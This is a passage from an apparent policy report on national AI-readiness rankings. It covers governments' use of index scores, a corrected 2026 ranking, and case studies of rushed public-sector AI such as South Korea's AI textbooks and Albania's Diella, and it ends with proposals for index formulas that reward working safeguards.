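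The statements also make it unclear what the index measures. Ukraine's ministry reported a "record level of digitalization of government services" of 99.63 per cent, but a score of 99.63 does not mean that Ukraine has digitised that share of its services. The ministry may have taken the figure from a smaller part of the index, since the corrected report gives the country 80.24 for public-sector adoption and 83.00 for governance. Digital Watch cited Kazakhstan's score of 73.59 for public-sector adoption after mentioning the widespread adoption of AI in the country's administration, although a country can earn much of that score with ordinary online services.

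Governments publicize good scores for protection as well as for speed. Egypt's ministry pointed out that the country came first in the Arab world for resilience. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reported that the kingdom came seventh for governance and ninth for public-sector adoption, and quoted an SDAIA official who credited a "deliberate whole-of-government approach". Two years earlier, the kingdom had come first for government strategy in Tortoise Media's index, a result that Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Earns Top Marks in Global AI Index for National Strategy* listed among the country's achievements. Because an index with several sub-scores gives most governments a good result to publicize, the publicity is weak evidence of what they are trying to improve.

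### The ranking that changed in January

Several of these announcements turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 Oxford Insights replaced the whole report. Iida and colleagues write in a footnote that the December version had "incorrect scores and rankings" but do not give a cause.

Cruz, a reporter for the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, had listed the December ranks of 17 Asian countries. Thirteen of those ranks changed. The table combines some of these with the ranks that other countries had announced.

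| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 57th | 45th |
| Philippines | 49th | 43rd |
| South Korea | 8th | 5th |
| Kazakhstan | 60th | 58th |
| Egypt | 51st | 52nd |
| Ukraine | 40th | 41st |
| China | 6th | 8th |
| Indonesia | 42nd | 46th |
| Taiwan | 26th | 31st |

The Philippines' total score rose by 2.75 points. About two-thirds of that came from the governance pillar, where its score rose from 70.84 to 83.34. Other countries' scores also rose, so a country could gain points and still lose places. China's total rose from 75.55 to about 76.3 and Egypt's from 57.5 to about 59.1, but both countries fell in the ranking.

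An error of this size matters to any government with a rank target. If Vietnam had promised to reach the top 50 by the end of 2025, it would have missed the target in December and entered the top 50 in January, even if its minister had done nothing in between. Because a mistake can move a country 12 places, officials should be reluctant to make anyone's job depend on its rank.

Egypt and Ukraine each announced a rank one place higher than their corrected one. An uncorrected copy of Egypt's announcement was still on the Cairo governorate's website in August 2026, and Ukraine's statement gives the old rank without a correction. Because the difference was only one place, officials may have missed the change or thought it too small to mention. Uzbekistan's statement of August 2026 used the corrected rank. Three countries are too few to show whether governments generally correct such figures,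 but the Egyptian and Ukrainian statements suggest that at least some ministries care more about announcing a rank than about keeping it accurate.

The Philippine coverage also shows that a ranking can prompt calls for equipment, skills and rules. When Cruz asked local experts about the results, Dominic Ligot of the Philippine AI Business Association named infrastructure and public-sector adoption as the country's biggest weaknesses. The country's December score for adoption, however, was less than two points below its score for governance, which Ligot considered strong. Ligot wanted more data centres and a faster code of conduct for AI. Reynaldo Lugtu, who runs a digital consultancy, wanted better rural connections and more training. Lugtu's complaint about pilots was that they had reached too few people. In remote provinces, Lugtu said, AI "exists in press releases and pilot projects more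 than in daily life".

### Ties between compilers and governments

Oxford Insights needs governments as sources of information as well as clients. In the 2025 report, Iida and colleagues invite countries to submit evidence of their work for the 2026 edition. This could help countries whose documents foreign researchers overlook, a problem Levy Yeyati raised. It will help most where officials have time to prepare a good submission. Uzbekistan has already given a centre and an institute the job of improving its ranking, whereas a small state may have nobody to spare. Governments also choose what to send, so the invented welfare ministry would gladly report its new fraud model but would be much less likely to mention the 80-week queue for appeals.

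One of the six members of the index's advisory council advises Bangladesh's AI transformation programme, and another is director of AI innovation at AI Singapore, a national programme. Singapore ranks 7th and Bangladesh 75th, so a seat on the council does not guarantee a high rank, and nothing indicates that either adviser influenced a score. People who have worked in government can also help the compilers choose sensible indicators, but they probably know more about launching AI systems than about being affected by them.

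Rank targets also create business for consultants. Uzbekistan's government told officials to have international experts analyse its position in AI rankings, a service that a firm with its own index is well placed to sell. The plan names no firm, and there is no evidence that Oxford Insights got the work. The World Bank had a more serious conflict of interest of this kind with its Doing Business rankings.

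The World Bank still works closely with governments that quote its assessments. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) publicised the praise the kingdom had received in a Bank report on AI and development (*World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment*, 2026). The ministry disclosed that its minister had sat on the report's advisory panel and that Saudi bodies had taken part in consultations. It also mentioned the kingdom's second place in the Bank's index of government technology. Governments are useful advisers on such a report, but readers who see only the praise may think it is fully independent.

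Technology companies that sponsor indexes of AI use can also help countries raise their scores. In May 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry and Google launched a series of AI training courses for civil servants. Training is one of the five dimensions of the Public Sector AI Adoption Index, which Google sponsors, so if the index were extended to Ukraine, Google's courses could raise the country's score. The courses may still be excellent, and may even teach staff to question a model's results.

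### Research on the influence of AI rankings

Researchers have written more about what AI rankings recommend than about what governments do in response. Erkkilä examined four established indices on competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and three newer ones on AI, including those of Oxford Insights and Tortoise. He traced where each index got its data and analysed the language of the reports. The newer indices, he found, took most of their data from existing measures and so presented AI as another contest for talent and economic strength.

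Erkkilä calls the result a policy script, meaning a diagnosis of a problem and a set of measures for solving it. Uzbekistan's targets, which include software sales, specialists and laboratories, fit such a script well, but a trade ministry that had never seen an AI index might have chosen the same ones. Erkkilä studied the indices' documents and did not test whether governments followed them.

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index" when they should invest for their citizens. He claims that the United Arab Emirates created prominent AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. He also argues that the European Union's good results in indices that value regulation reinforced its ambition to regulate AI. If that is right, rankings encouraged safeguards there.

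His clearest evidence that governments try to raise their scores is in a footnote. Several Latin American countries, he writes, published AI strategies, often in English, so that index publishers such as Oxford Insights would notice them, even when there was hardly any money to implement them. He calls this anecdotal, and it would be an example of compliance on paper rather than hasty deployment. He also notes that Brazil and Chile invested in ethics and rights, although he argues that this earned them little credit in the rankings. His examples suggest that governments respond to rankings in different ways, and that some pursue their own aims regardless.

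Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues tested whether countries that adopt a national AI strategy also improve in other ways. Their statistical study, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, published in *Frontiers in Political Science* in July 2026, used data from 2019 to 2023 to examine changes around the time countries adopted their first strategy. The outcomes included the UN's e-government index, broadband access and indicators of diplomatic capacity. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. The researchers conclude that AI readiness is a sign of what a state might be able to do later, and that no one has shown that it brings diplomatic influence now.

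This gives some support to the suspicion that strategies change little, but the test covers only a few years, and the UN publishes its index only every second year. The test also measures the effects of adopting a strategy for any reason, which might be a ranking, a donor's advice or a neighbour's example.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also found closer agreement between measures than Levy Yeyati did. Their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.7 between five sources, compared with his 0.47 between five indices. This is probably because their sources include the UN's e-government index and broadband subscriptions, which tend to rise with general development. A government that ranks badly on all of these will struggle to find a flattering measure, while one that is strong in research or start-ups has more choice.

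None of these three studies tests whether governments changed the policies that earned points once an AI ranking existed, as Doshi and colleagues did for Doing Business. For now, the evidence that AI rankings influence governments comes mainly from documents like Uzbekistan's. The proposals that its officials were due to give the cabinet in September 2025 would be especially revealing. If they recommended more AI in public services to improve the country's rank, critics would have strong evidence of a link between a ranking and deployment. A recommendation to create an office to monitor risks would instead suggest that the same target had encouraged oversight.

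## Rushed government AI projects and what drove them

South Korea's government introduced AI textbooks in schools in March 2025, and parliament revoked their textbook status in August. The project is unusually well documented because the education ministry published its plans two years before the launch and state auditors later examined how officials had made their decisions. If AI rankings made the ministry hurry, the published plans are the best place to look for evidence.

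### South Korea's AI textbooks

The ministry (교육부) announced the project in February 2023 in its digital education plan, *디지털 기반 교육혁신 방안* (2023). The software would work out what each pupil had understood, choose suitable exercises and report the results to teachers and parents. A detailed schedule followed in June in *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023). Pupils in four year groups would start with mathematics, English and computing in 2025, and other subjects would follow by 2028.

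Officials said they wanted to give every child the individual teaching that well-off families bought privately. Education minister Lee Ju-ho made the same case to Park and Cho (2023). Their article, *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education*, put spending on private tuition at a record 26 trillion won ($20 billion) the year before. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* also mentions pressure from the move to online lessons during COVID-19 and from the falling number of pupils.

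Lee also said the project would make South Korea the first country to use such technology in schools on this scale. The vice minister wrote of the "world's first nationwide introduction of AI digital textbooks" (Jang (2023), in *AI digital textbooks*). A research report for the ministry's project described the policy in almost the same words (윤, 박 and colleagues (2023), in *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서*).

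The ministry planned some safeguards. Publishers could not use pupils' data for their other products or send it abroad. Schools would keep paper textbooks alongside the software for three years. In February the ministry had aimed to train 40 per cent of teachers of the first subjects by the end of 2024, but the June plan called for all of them to finish training before the launch.

The plan for testing the new textbooks was weak. The ministry chose 300 pilot schools for 2023 and planned 700 for 2024, but these were to use teaching software that private companies already sold, because the new textbooks did not exist yet. Under the June schedule, publishers would finish the textbooks in May 2024 and examiners would approve them by August. Teachers would test the approved versions from September to February, but schools had to choose among them in September and October, before the tests were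 over. There would have been almost no time to fix a serious fault found in February.

South Korea's state auditors reported on 17 December 2025 that the ministry had gone ahead with the textbooks without a pilot, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. Officials had decided on the 2025 launch in seven internal meetings, without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry gave publishers its development guidelines in August 2023 but the key technical standards only in December, so some publishers had to redesign their systems.

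This was a hasty deployment under the three-part test. Schools used the textbooks in real lessons, and a child whom the software assesses wrongly may get the wrong exercises for months. Lee hoped universities would eventually assess applicants on their work with the software, which would have made such errors more serious. The ministry needed to test the software in ordinary classrooms before using it nationally, and the auditors found that it had not.

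The direct harm to pupils was probably small, because few used the textbooks. In the schools that chose them, 60 per cent of pupils on average never logged in, and only 8.1 per cent used them on more than ten days between March and May 2025. Hong (2026), in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*, reports that between 30 and 40 per cent of schools adopted them. Together these figures suggest that roughly 12 to 16 per cent of the intended pupils logged in at least once. In 2022, between 9 and 15 per cent of pupils had opened the older digital textbooks, which the ministry replaced partly because so few pupils used them. This comparison is rough because the periods and school years differ, but the new textbooks don't seem to have reached many more children.

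The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at pilot schools. Of these, 85.5 per cent had never used the textbooks or had stopped, most often because they saw little benefit over paper. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reported a survey by the publishers and their association in which over 75 per cent of active users found the textbooks useful. Both results can be true, because a survey of active users mostly leaves out teachers who disliked the software and stopped using it.

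The financial damage was larger. Hong reports that the government spent 1.41 trillion won (about $910 million) on preparations between 2023 and 2025, and that the industry says it invested another 800 billion won. In June 2026 more than ten publishers sued the ministry for about 200 billion won. They had already filed a constitutional complaint, but they do not expect a ruling on it for at least two years.

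### No AI ranking in the Korean plans

Neither of the ministry's 2023 plans mentions an AI ranking. That doesn't settle officials' motives, since they may leave an embarrassing one out of a public document. But they were willing to use international comparisons. In February they cited Estonia's places in the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds (fourth in science, fifth in reading and eighth in mathematics) as proof that digital schooling could work. In June they used PISA data to show that Korean pupils were poor at telling facts from opinions, and quoted the British education secretary calling South Korea an AI power. If they had wanted a better AI rank, they would have had little reason to hide it.

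Officials' silence about a ranking is stronger evidence that it didn't motivate them if officials with that motive would usually mention it. Suppose a reader starts with a one-in-five chance that a ranking was an important motive. If officials with that motive would mention it half the time, and others never would, silence lowers the chance to one in nine.

The school calendar explains the launch date better. A new national curriculum was due to start in the same four grades in March 2025, when those pupils needed new textbooks anyway. If the ministry had waited a year for a proper pilot, schools would have started the new curriculum with paper textbooks and switched later, which would have been awkward but would not have put any child at risk.

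### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people use online public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join the cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025)). Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described Diella's job as assessing each bid independently.

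Diella did not start awarding contracts, so it is a less extreme case of haste than the announcement alone suggests. Alfapress' *New York Times: Diella's creators accused of corruption*, which relays the American newspaper's reporting, explains that in practice Diella helped citizens with online applications and would "soon" summarise bids. A model that awards contracts could bankrupt an honest firm, so the government would need to test it, publish its criteria and let losing bidders appeal to a person who could reverse the decision. In August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

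As a judge of tenders, Diella does not meet the test's first condition, real use. The chatbot is in use, but a wrong answer about a form does much less harm than a wrongly awarded contract, and people can still ask an official. The appointment resembles the hypothetical "national AI fraud shield" that a minister announces and no office uses.

The government may yet be too hasty if it gives Diella real power over tenders. In December 2025 prosecutors took measures against the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). They accuse officials there of rigging tenders, though not the one for Diella, and by August 2026 they had indicted nobody. An agency in that position should not be the only body that can check whether its software treats bidders fairly. Separately, the broadcaster DW reported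 that an actor is suing for €1 million in damages over the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar. The government denies misusing her likeness.

No known official statement links Diella to an AI ranking. Rama's stated aim was to fight corruption, which Albania must do to join the European Union (EU), as it hopes to by 2030. Prestige also mattered, as shown by a speech to AKSHI's staff that the Albanian Government published on its website. The speech praised them for creating "something spoken about worldwide" and promised that AI in procurement would become a model for others. A prime minister can win such attention in a day, without waiting for the next annual index.

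### Abu Dhabi's 2027 deadline

Abu Dhabi's government aims to become the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. According to the UAE Government, the emirate plans to automate all of its government processes and introduce more than 200 AI systems, with 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for digital infrastructure. That averages more than one new system a week over the strategy's three years.

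Officials have put much of this into use. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced in July that 35,000 civil servants had Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In February the department had agreed with Inception, a company in the Emirati technology group G42, to build AI into procurement and personnel management. The government says its AutoGov system renews licences and books medical appointments without being asked, according to Eye of Riyadh.

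These uses call for different safeguards. An official can correct a bad draft from Copilot before sending it. If AutoGov renews a licence that the holder no longer wants, an easy refund may be enough protection. Software that rejects a bidder or marks an employee for dismissal needs independent testing and a proper way to appeal.

The government has made some preparations. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says that training covers responsible use and that every government body has a chief data and AI officer. The Department of Government Enablement says that 95 per cent of public employees completed AI training in 2025. But the new officers are responsible for both driving adoption and governing it, so an officer who delays a system to test it will fall behind on adoption. The ministry that divided ten units of effort between deployment and safeguards faced a similar tradeoff.

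It is unclear whether Abu Dhabi's programme is hasty. Its government publishes figures on speed and satisfaction, including a 92.5 per cent satisfaction rate for TAMM, its services app, but these don't measure how often automated decisions are wrong or how many people get them reversed. A target of 100 per cent automation by a fixed year gives officials a reason to launch systems that are not ready. Showing that they have done so would require examining individual systems.

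Officials have given economic and administrative reasons. At the launch of the strategy, the chairman of the Department of Government Enablement spoke of better services, more efficient government and growth. Akin's *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* reports that the plan should contribute 24 billion dirhams to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs. Here too, no known official statement ties the deadline to an AI ranking.

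The Copilot licences could hardly have helped the UAE climb Microsoft's table of AI use. The UAE has about 11 million people, so even if none of the 35,000 civil servants had used AI before, the licences would raise the national figure by less than half a percentage point.

### The Netherlands and Australia before the rankings

Two of the best-known failures of automated government began before Oxford Insights published its first index in 2017.

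From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out applications for childcare benefits that might contain errors or fraud. The model learned from past cases and considered, among other things, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Under a harsh reading of the law, parents who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

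The case meets the test of haste because a wrong decision could ruin a family, yet the authority had no working protection against discrimination and parents found it extremely hard to get decisions reversed. But the model was only part of the problem. Officials treated many parents as fraudsters without using it, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if they had picked files at random. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher line on fraud, particularly after news reports in 2013 about gangs that claimed benefits in the names of people from Bulgaria.

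Australian officials piloted the Robodebt scheme, which used no AI in the modern sense, in 2015 and expanded it in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each one. For example, someone might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their yearly income would be A$19,500, which averages A$750 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$750 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and calculate a debt.

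The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful unless the law changed, and the government later conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned it in 2023.

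Robodebt meets every condition of the test except that its software was simple. Its pilot did not protect anyone, because the main fault was in the scheme's legal basis and a pilot could test only whether the software did what officials had asked. The motive is unusually clear because ministers had budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings.

These cases show that governments can rush automated decisions without pressure from AI rankings, but not that rankings are harmless today. A government that once hurried to save money may now also want to raise its ranking, which could lead a ministry to deploy a system it would otherwise have delayed.

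Iida and colleagues now place the Netherlands 4th and Australia 9th in the Oxford Insights index. A defender of rankings could reply that both countries have learned from their scandals. The Dutch government, for example, opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022 and gave the data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising them. Such reforms might raise a country's governance score, so a scandal could eventually help its rank, even though the score would not account for the families who lost their benefits.

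### Weighing the other causes

| Project | Hasty? | Main reason officials gave | Other pressures | AI ranking in the official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's textbooks | Yes | Individual teaching, less private tuition | New curriculum in 2025; wish to be first | None in either 2023 plan |
| Albania's Diella | Not for tenders, which it does not yet judge | Ending corruption | EU membership; attention abroad | None found |
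| Abu Dhabi's AI-native government | Unclear | Better services, efficiency, growth | Wish to be first | None found |
| Dutch benefits model | Yes | Catching fraud and errors | Politicians' demands for toughness | Began before the index |
| Robodebt | Yes, though not AI | Recovering overpayments | Savings in the budget | Began before the index |

Budget savings are the best-supported cause of haste in the historical cases, and they explain almost all of the haste in Robodebt. Once a finance ministry has counted on the savings, a delay for testing creates a budget shortfall. Savings are a poor explanation for the Korean textbooks, because the ministry expected subscriptions to cost 2.8 trillion won over four years. It hoped to save parents money, which is a reason to start the project but not to skip a pilot.

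Elections had more to do with stopping the Korean project than with starting it. The textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office in 2025 after declaring martial law. The new president had promised to downgrade them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Pledged 'Educational Material', Ministry Begins 'Certification'*. The ministry's plans contain no evidence that it launched the textbooks early for fear that a successor would cancel them, although that motive would fit the dates, since Yoon's term was due to end in 2027.

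Suppliers stood to gain from several of these projects. In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft and G42 benefit when the government buys more AI quickly. The Korean publishers also wanted sales, but they are unlikely to have asked for the rush. They had to build their products before getting the technical standards, so a later launch would have suited them better, as long as schools still had to buy the textbooks.

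Rivalry between powers is more visible in national strategies than in these projects. The stated vision of South Korea's latest plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), is to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and the committee behind it cites American and Chinese plans as background. The government evidently kept its ambition after losing its best-known school project, since the plan came out in February 2026, six months after parliament downgraded the textbooks.

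The physicist writing in The Pioneer suggests that automation appeals to governments because it lets officials blame the system, ministries blame the supplier, and suppliers blame the technical complexity. This might explain why agencies keep a faulty system running, as Australia's did for years. It is less convincing as a reason to launch one early, since a minister who announces a world first is easy to blame if it fails.

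Of these causes, the wish to be first is the most similar to the wish for a higher rank, and officials in South Korea and Abu Dhabi have expressed it themselves. A country gets about the same credit in an index for a good system launched this year or next, but it can no longer be first once another country has launched. A minister who wants a world first therefore has more reason to skip a six-month trial than one who wants a higher rank.

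Ministers liked world firsts long before anyone ranked countries on AI, and a launch that gets worldwide coverage would be just as attractive without the indices. Rankings may still have contributed to ministers' desire to be first, and no project file could rule that out. But if rankings matter only as one part of a general taste for international comparison, they are a minor cause of haste.

### What happened to the rank of governments that stopped

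South Korea slowed its rollout of AI digital textbooks in stages, whereas a government that fears for its rank might refuse to withdraw a bad system. In October 2024 the heads of the regional education offices wrote that the education ministry needed to go more slowly (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal After 2026"*). The next month the ministry dropped its plans for AI textbooks in Korean language and home economics and delayed those for social studies and science by a year (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*). The World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) presented these changes as a response to feedback.

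In January 2025 the ministry let schools decide whether to use the software. On 4 August parliament limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, which removed the legal and financial basis for using the software in schools, according to The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks, leaving schools, companies without funding* (2025). Yoo (2025), in *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*, reported that supporters saw the change as a necessary pause in a hasty launch, while critics feared for the country's long-term ambitions in AI.

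South Korea ranks fifth in the 2025 index. The Netherlands and Australia also stopped their systems, in 2020 or shortly before. All three countries that withdrew a system are now in the top ten, so withdrawal has not kept them from ranking high.

It might still have lowered their ranks by a few places, but their strong infrastructure and skills would make the drop hard to see. Comparing South Korea's rank before and after August 2025 would not help, because Oxford Insights changed its method. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the same period, which one project could not plausibly explain. Oxford Insights may also have collected some of its data before the Korean vote.

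Public-sector adoption makes up 15% of the overall score, so a country that lost ten points for adoption by withdrawing a system would lose 1.5 points overall. In the middle of the ranking, that is enough to drop several places. But one withdrawal is unlikely to lower the adoption score by ten points, since ordinary online services count towards it too. The publishers' lawsuit was a much greater threat to the Korean government than any index.

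Iida and colleagues write more warmly about launches than about withdrawals. Under the heading "AI is moving from strategy to reality", they praise Estonia's AI Leap, a programme to bring AI into schools, and a new centre for expanding the use of AI in Nigeria. They add that success in AI takes time and needs long-term direction and investment. An education minister could read this as encouragement to start an ambitious school programme, but would be unlikely to read it as advice to skip the pilot.

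### Projects that nobody hears about

All five projects attracted wide attention, so they are a poor sample. A tax office that tests a model for a year and then uses it without trouble rarely makes the news. If a ministry considers a fraud model and decides against it, the only record may be the minutes of a meeting.

This can mislead someone looking for the effect of rankings. In an invented example, a group of governments runs 1,000 AI projects, and the officials in charge of 200 of them have a target rank to reach.

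| | Target rank | No target rank |
|---|---|---|
| Careful projects | 180 | 720 |
| Hasty projects | 20 | 80 |
| Share that are hasty | 10% | 10% |

A comparison that included careful projects would show that officials with a target rank were no more likely than others to be hasty. A researcher who collected only scandals could still find 20 hasty projects run by such officials and write an alarming book about them.

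Rankings could lead to more hasty deployments without making officials more careless, and even the full table would not show this. Suppose that half of the 200 projects with a target rank would never have started without it, and that ten of those 100 extra projects are hasty. The rankings have then led to ten hasty deployments, although the share of hasty projects is the same in both columns. To discover this, the researcher would need to know which projects governments would not have started without a target rank, which is the hardest thing to find out.

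The missing cases can also make rankings look less influential than they are. If officials with a target rank hide their failures more carefully to protect the country's image, those failures will be underrepresented among public scandals. The absence of AI rankings from these five cases is therefore only moderate evidence that rankings rarely cause haste.

Scandals are also easier to discover in some countries than in others. South Korea's auditors investigated the textbooks at parliament's request, and Australia and the Netherlands have independent courts and a free press. In Abu Dhabi, most information comes from the government that runs the programme. A count of public scandals would therefore make open countries look more reckless than closed ones.

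Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint publication by Europe's state audit offices, starts with the ordinary spread of AI from pilots to full use in public services. If audit offices asked every agency in such a sample who set the launch date and why, researchers could compare careful projects with hasty ones and count how often a ranking played a part in each group.

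## Designing rankings that give credit for safeguards

The compilers of an index can change how many points a hasty deployment earns by combining existing scores differently. Suppose an index gives each country one score for deployment and one for safeguards, both out of 100. Country A has deployed AI widely with little protection, Country B scores near the middle on both, and Country C protects people well but uses little AI.

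### Multiplication, minimums and caps

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment score | 90 | 55 | 20 |
| Safeguards score | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Plain average | 55 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 42.4 | 52.4 | 42.4 |
| Average, counting deployment only up to the safeguards score | 20 | 50 | 55 |

The plain average puts A ahead of B, because A's deployment makes up for its weak safeguards. For the geometric mean, the compiler multiplies the two scores and takes the square root:

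A: √(90 × 20) = 42.4

B: √(55 × 50) = 52.4

B now leads by ten points, and A's government has more to gain from improving safeguards than from increasing deployment. Under the plain average, ten more points on either score would add 5 to A's total. Under the geometric mean, ten more points on safeguards would add 9.5, while ten more on deployment would add only 2.3.

But multiplying the scores rewards balance rather than safety itself. C has A's scores reversed, so it also gets 42.4, and ten more points on deployment would add 9.5. A government that had been cautious about AI would therefore have more reason to launch systems than under the plain average.

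Malaysia leads Argentina by 4 points when the six pillars are averaged with the Oxford Insights weights. Multiplying the pillars with the same weights gives Malaysia 61.1 and Argentina 54.9, which widens the lead to about 6 points even though Malaysia's weakest pillar is resilience. Multiplication penalises a country's weakest pillar, but the penalty depends on that pillar's weight. Resilience has a weight of only 10 per cent, while Argentina's weakest pillar, development and diffusion, has 25 per cent. A compiler who wanted multiplication to penalise weak safeguards more heavily would also have to give safeguards more weight.

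A minimum threshold applies to safeguards alone. Suppose the compiler limits the total to 50 for any country that scores below 40 on safeguards. A's plain average of 55 then becomes 50, and B overtakes it. The drawback is that the total jumps at the threshold. If A raised its safeguards score to 39, its total would still be 50, but one more point would lift it to 65. Officials would try to gain that point any way they could, including by writing to the compiler to ask for a higher score.

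The rule in the last row of the table avoids this jump by counting deployment only up to the level of a country's safeguards. A gets credit for 20 of its 90 deployment points, and further launches don't raise its score until its safeguards improve. C can still raise its score by deploying more because it already has the safeguards. This rule comes closest to what the critics want, though anyone who thinks AI greatly improves public services will object to putting C first.

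All these rules also increase the reward for a fake safeguard. If A gained ten points on safeguards by passing a law that nobody enforced, its total would rise by 5 under the plain average, 9.5 under the geometric mean and 10 under the sliding cap. A better formula therefore helps only if the safeguards score depends on whether the safeguards work.

### Measuring whether safeguards work

Governments already produce many documents that a careless ranking compiler could count as safeguards. Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) covers eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Some had issued governance frameworks, set up oversight bodies or drafted AI laws, but the safeguards needed to give these force were weak, voluntary or absent, regardless of how much a country had adopted AI. The researchers could not find Tunisia's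 strategy, although the government and the media had referred to it.

A compiler could ask for results as well. A paper that turns UNICEF's guidance on AI and children into measurable requirements, *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), proposes at least three kinds of measure for each one:

- process, such as the share of systems that had an impact assessment
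- outcomes, such as the rate of harmful incidents and the time taken to resolve complaints
- remedies, such as the share of errors corrected and how often they recur

Levy Yeyati suggests measuring the share of public AI projects that publish bias tests and how often independent auditors examine high-risk systems. The World Bank made a similar change when it added a measure of building quality control to its Doing Business ranking.

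Officials can game these measures too. The invented welfare ministry suspended payments to 8,000 households, 4,000 of which appealed, and its appeals office decides 50 cases a week, or 400 in eight weeks. If an index scored the share of appeals decided within eight weeks, the ministry would get 10 per cent. It could raise its score by hiring staff, but it could also reach 100 per cent by making the appeal form so long that only 400 households finished it. The compiler could prevent this by dividing instead by the number of households whose payments were suspended, which gives 5 per cent whether or not the ministry lengthens the form.

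Rankings that count incidents penalise honest reporting. A ministry that checks its own decisions and publishes 4,000 wrongful suspensions looks worse than one that never checks and reports none, much as countries that recorded COVID-19 deaths carefully looked worse than those that did not. A compiler could instead give points for publishing an error rate, however high, and for correcting the errors. Some ministries would then pad their figures with easily corrected errors, such as misspelt names, so an outsider would still have to recheck a sample of cases.

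Few governments could supply figures on appeals and errors today. Even the OECD's much simpler measure of AI in government has gaps, and an index of appeals and errors would probably have to start with a few dozen countries that keep good records. The compiler would therefore learn least about the countries where people are most poorly protected.

### What a statistical audit checks

An outside auditor can test how far a ranking depends on choices that another compiler might reasonably have made differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) does this at publishers' request. It has audited the Global Innovation Index for 15 years in a row. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, publishes that index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025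 Global Innovation Index*, describe four steps:

1. They check that the indicators fit existing research and allow for differences in the size of economies.
2. They look for old or missing data, reporting errors and extreme values.
3. They test whether the indicators in each group move together, and whether each one has a noticeable effect on the scores.
4. They review the results and test whether the ranking holds up under other methods.

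Last, the auditors recalculated the ranking 5,000 times. Each time they drew new weights at random within set limits, chose one of three ways to deal with missing data, and used either an arithmetic or a geometric average. For 85 of the 139 economies, the middle 90 per cent of the results covered fewer than ten places. For Brunei, officially 88th, it covered 33 places.

On its own, switching to a geometric average made little difference to most ranks, probably because countries that do well on one part of innovation tend to do well on the others. The switch would matter more in an AI index, where a country such as the United Arab Emirates can score far higher for adoption than for resilience.

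According to the audit, the index's compilers also average the available figures when one is missing, which can raise or lower a country's rank. In an AI index, this would encourage governments to withhold unfavorable figures. A country with 80, 80 and 20 on three safeguard indicators would average 60, but withholding the third figure would raise its average to 80. The compiler could instead assume the worst, as American trafficking law normally does when a government withholds its enforcement figures, but that would be hard on poor states that have no figures to give.

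The innovation index excludes any economy with less than 66 per cent of the data for either half of the index. Before it adopted this rule in 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. In 2025 only seven did, and the auditors attribute the drop to the rule.

Statistics can't determine what an index should reward. One new indicator, the youth of a country's population, has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall innovation score, and the auditors recommended using it as background information rather than as a core part of the index. An indicator of whether appeals processes work might fit just as poorly with measures of computing power and adoption, and a compiler who cared only about statistical fit would drop it. Lagüera González and colleagues warn against doing so, because a weak statistical relationship doesn't make an indicator unsuitable.

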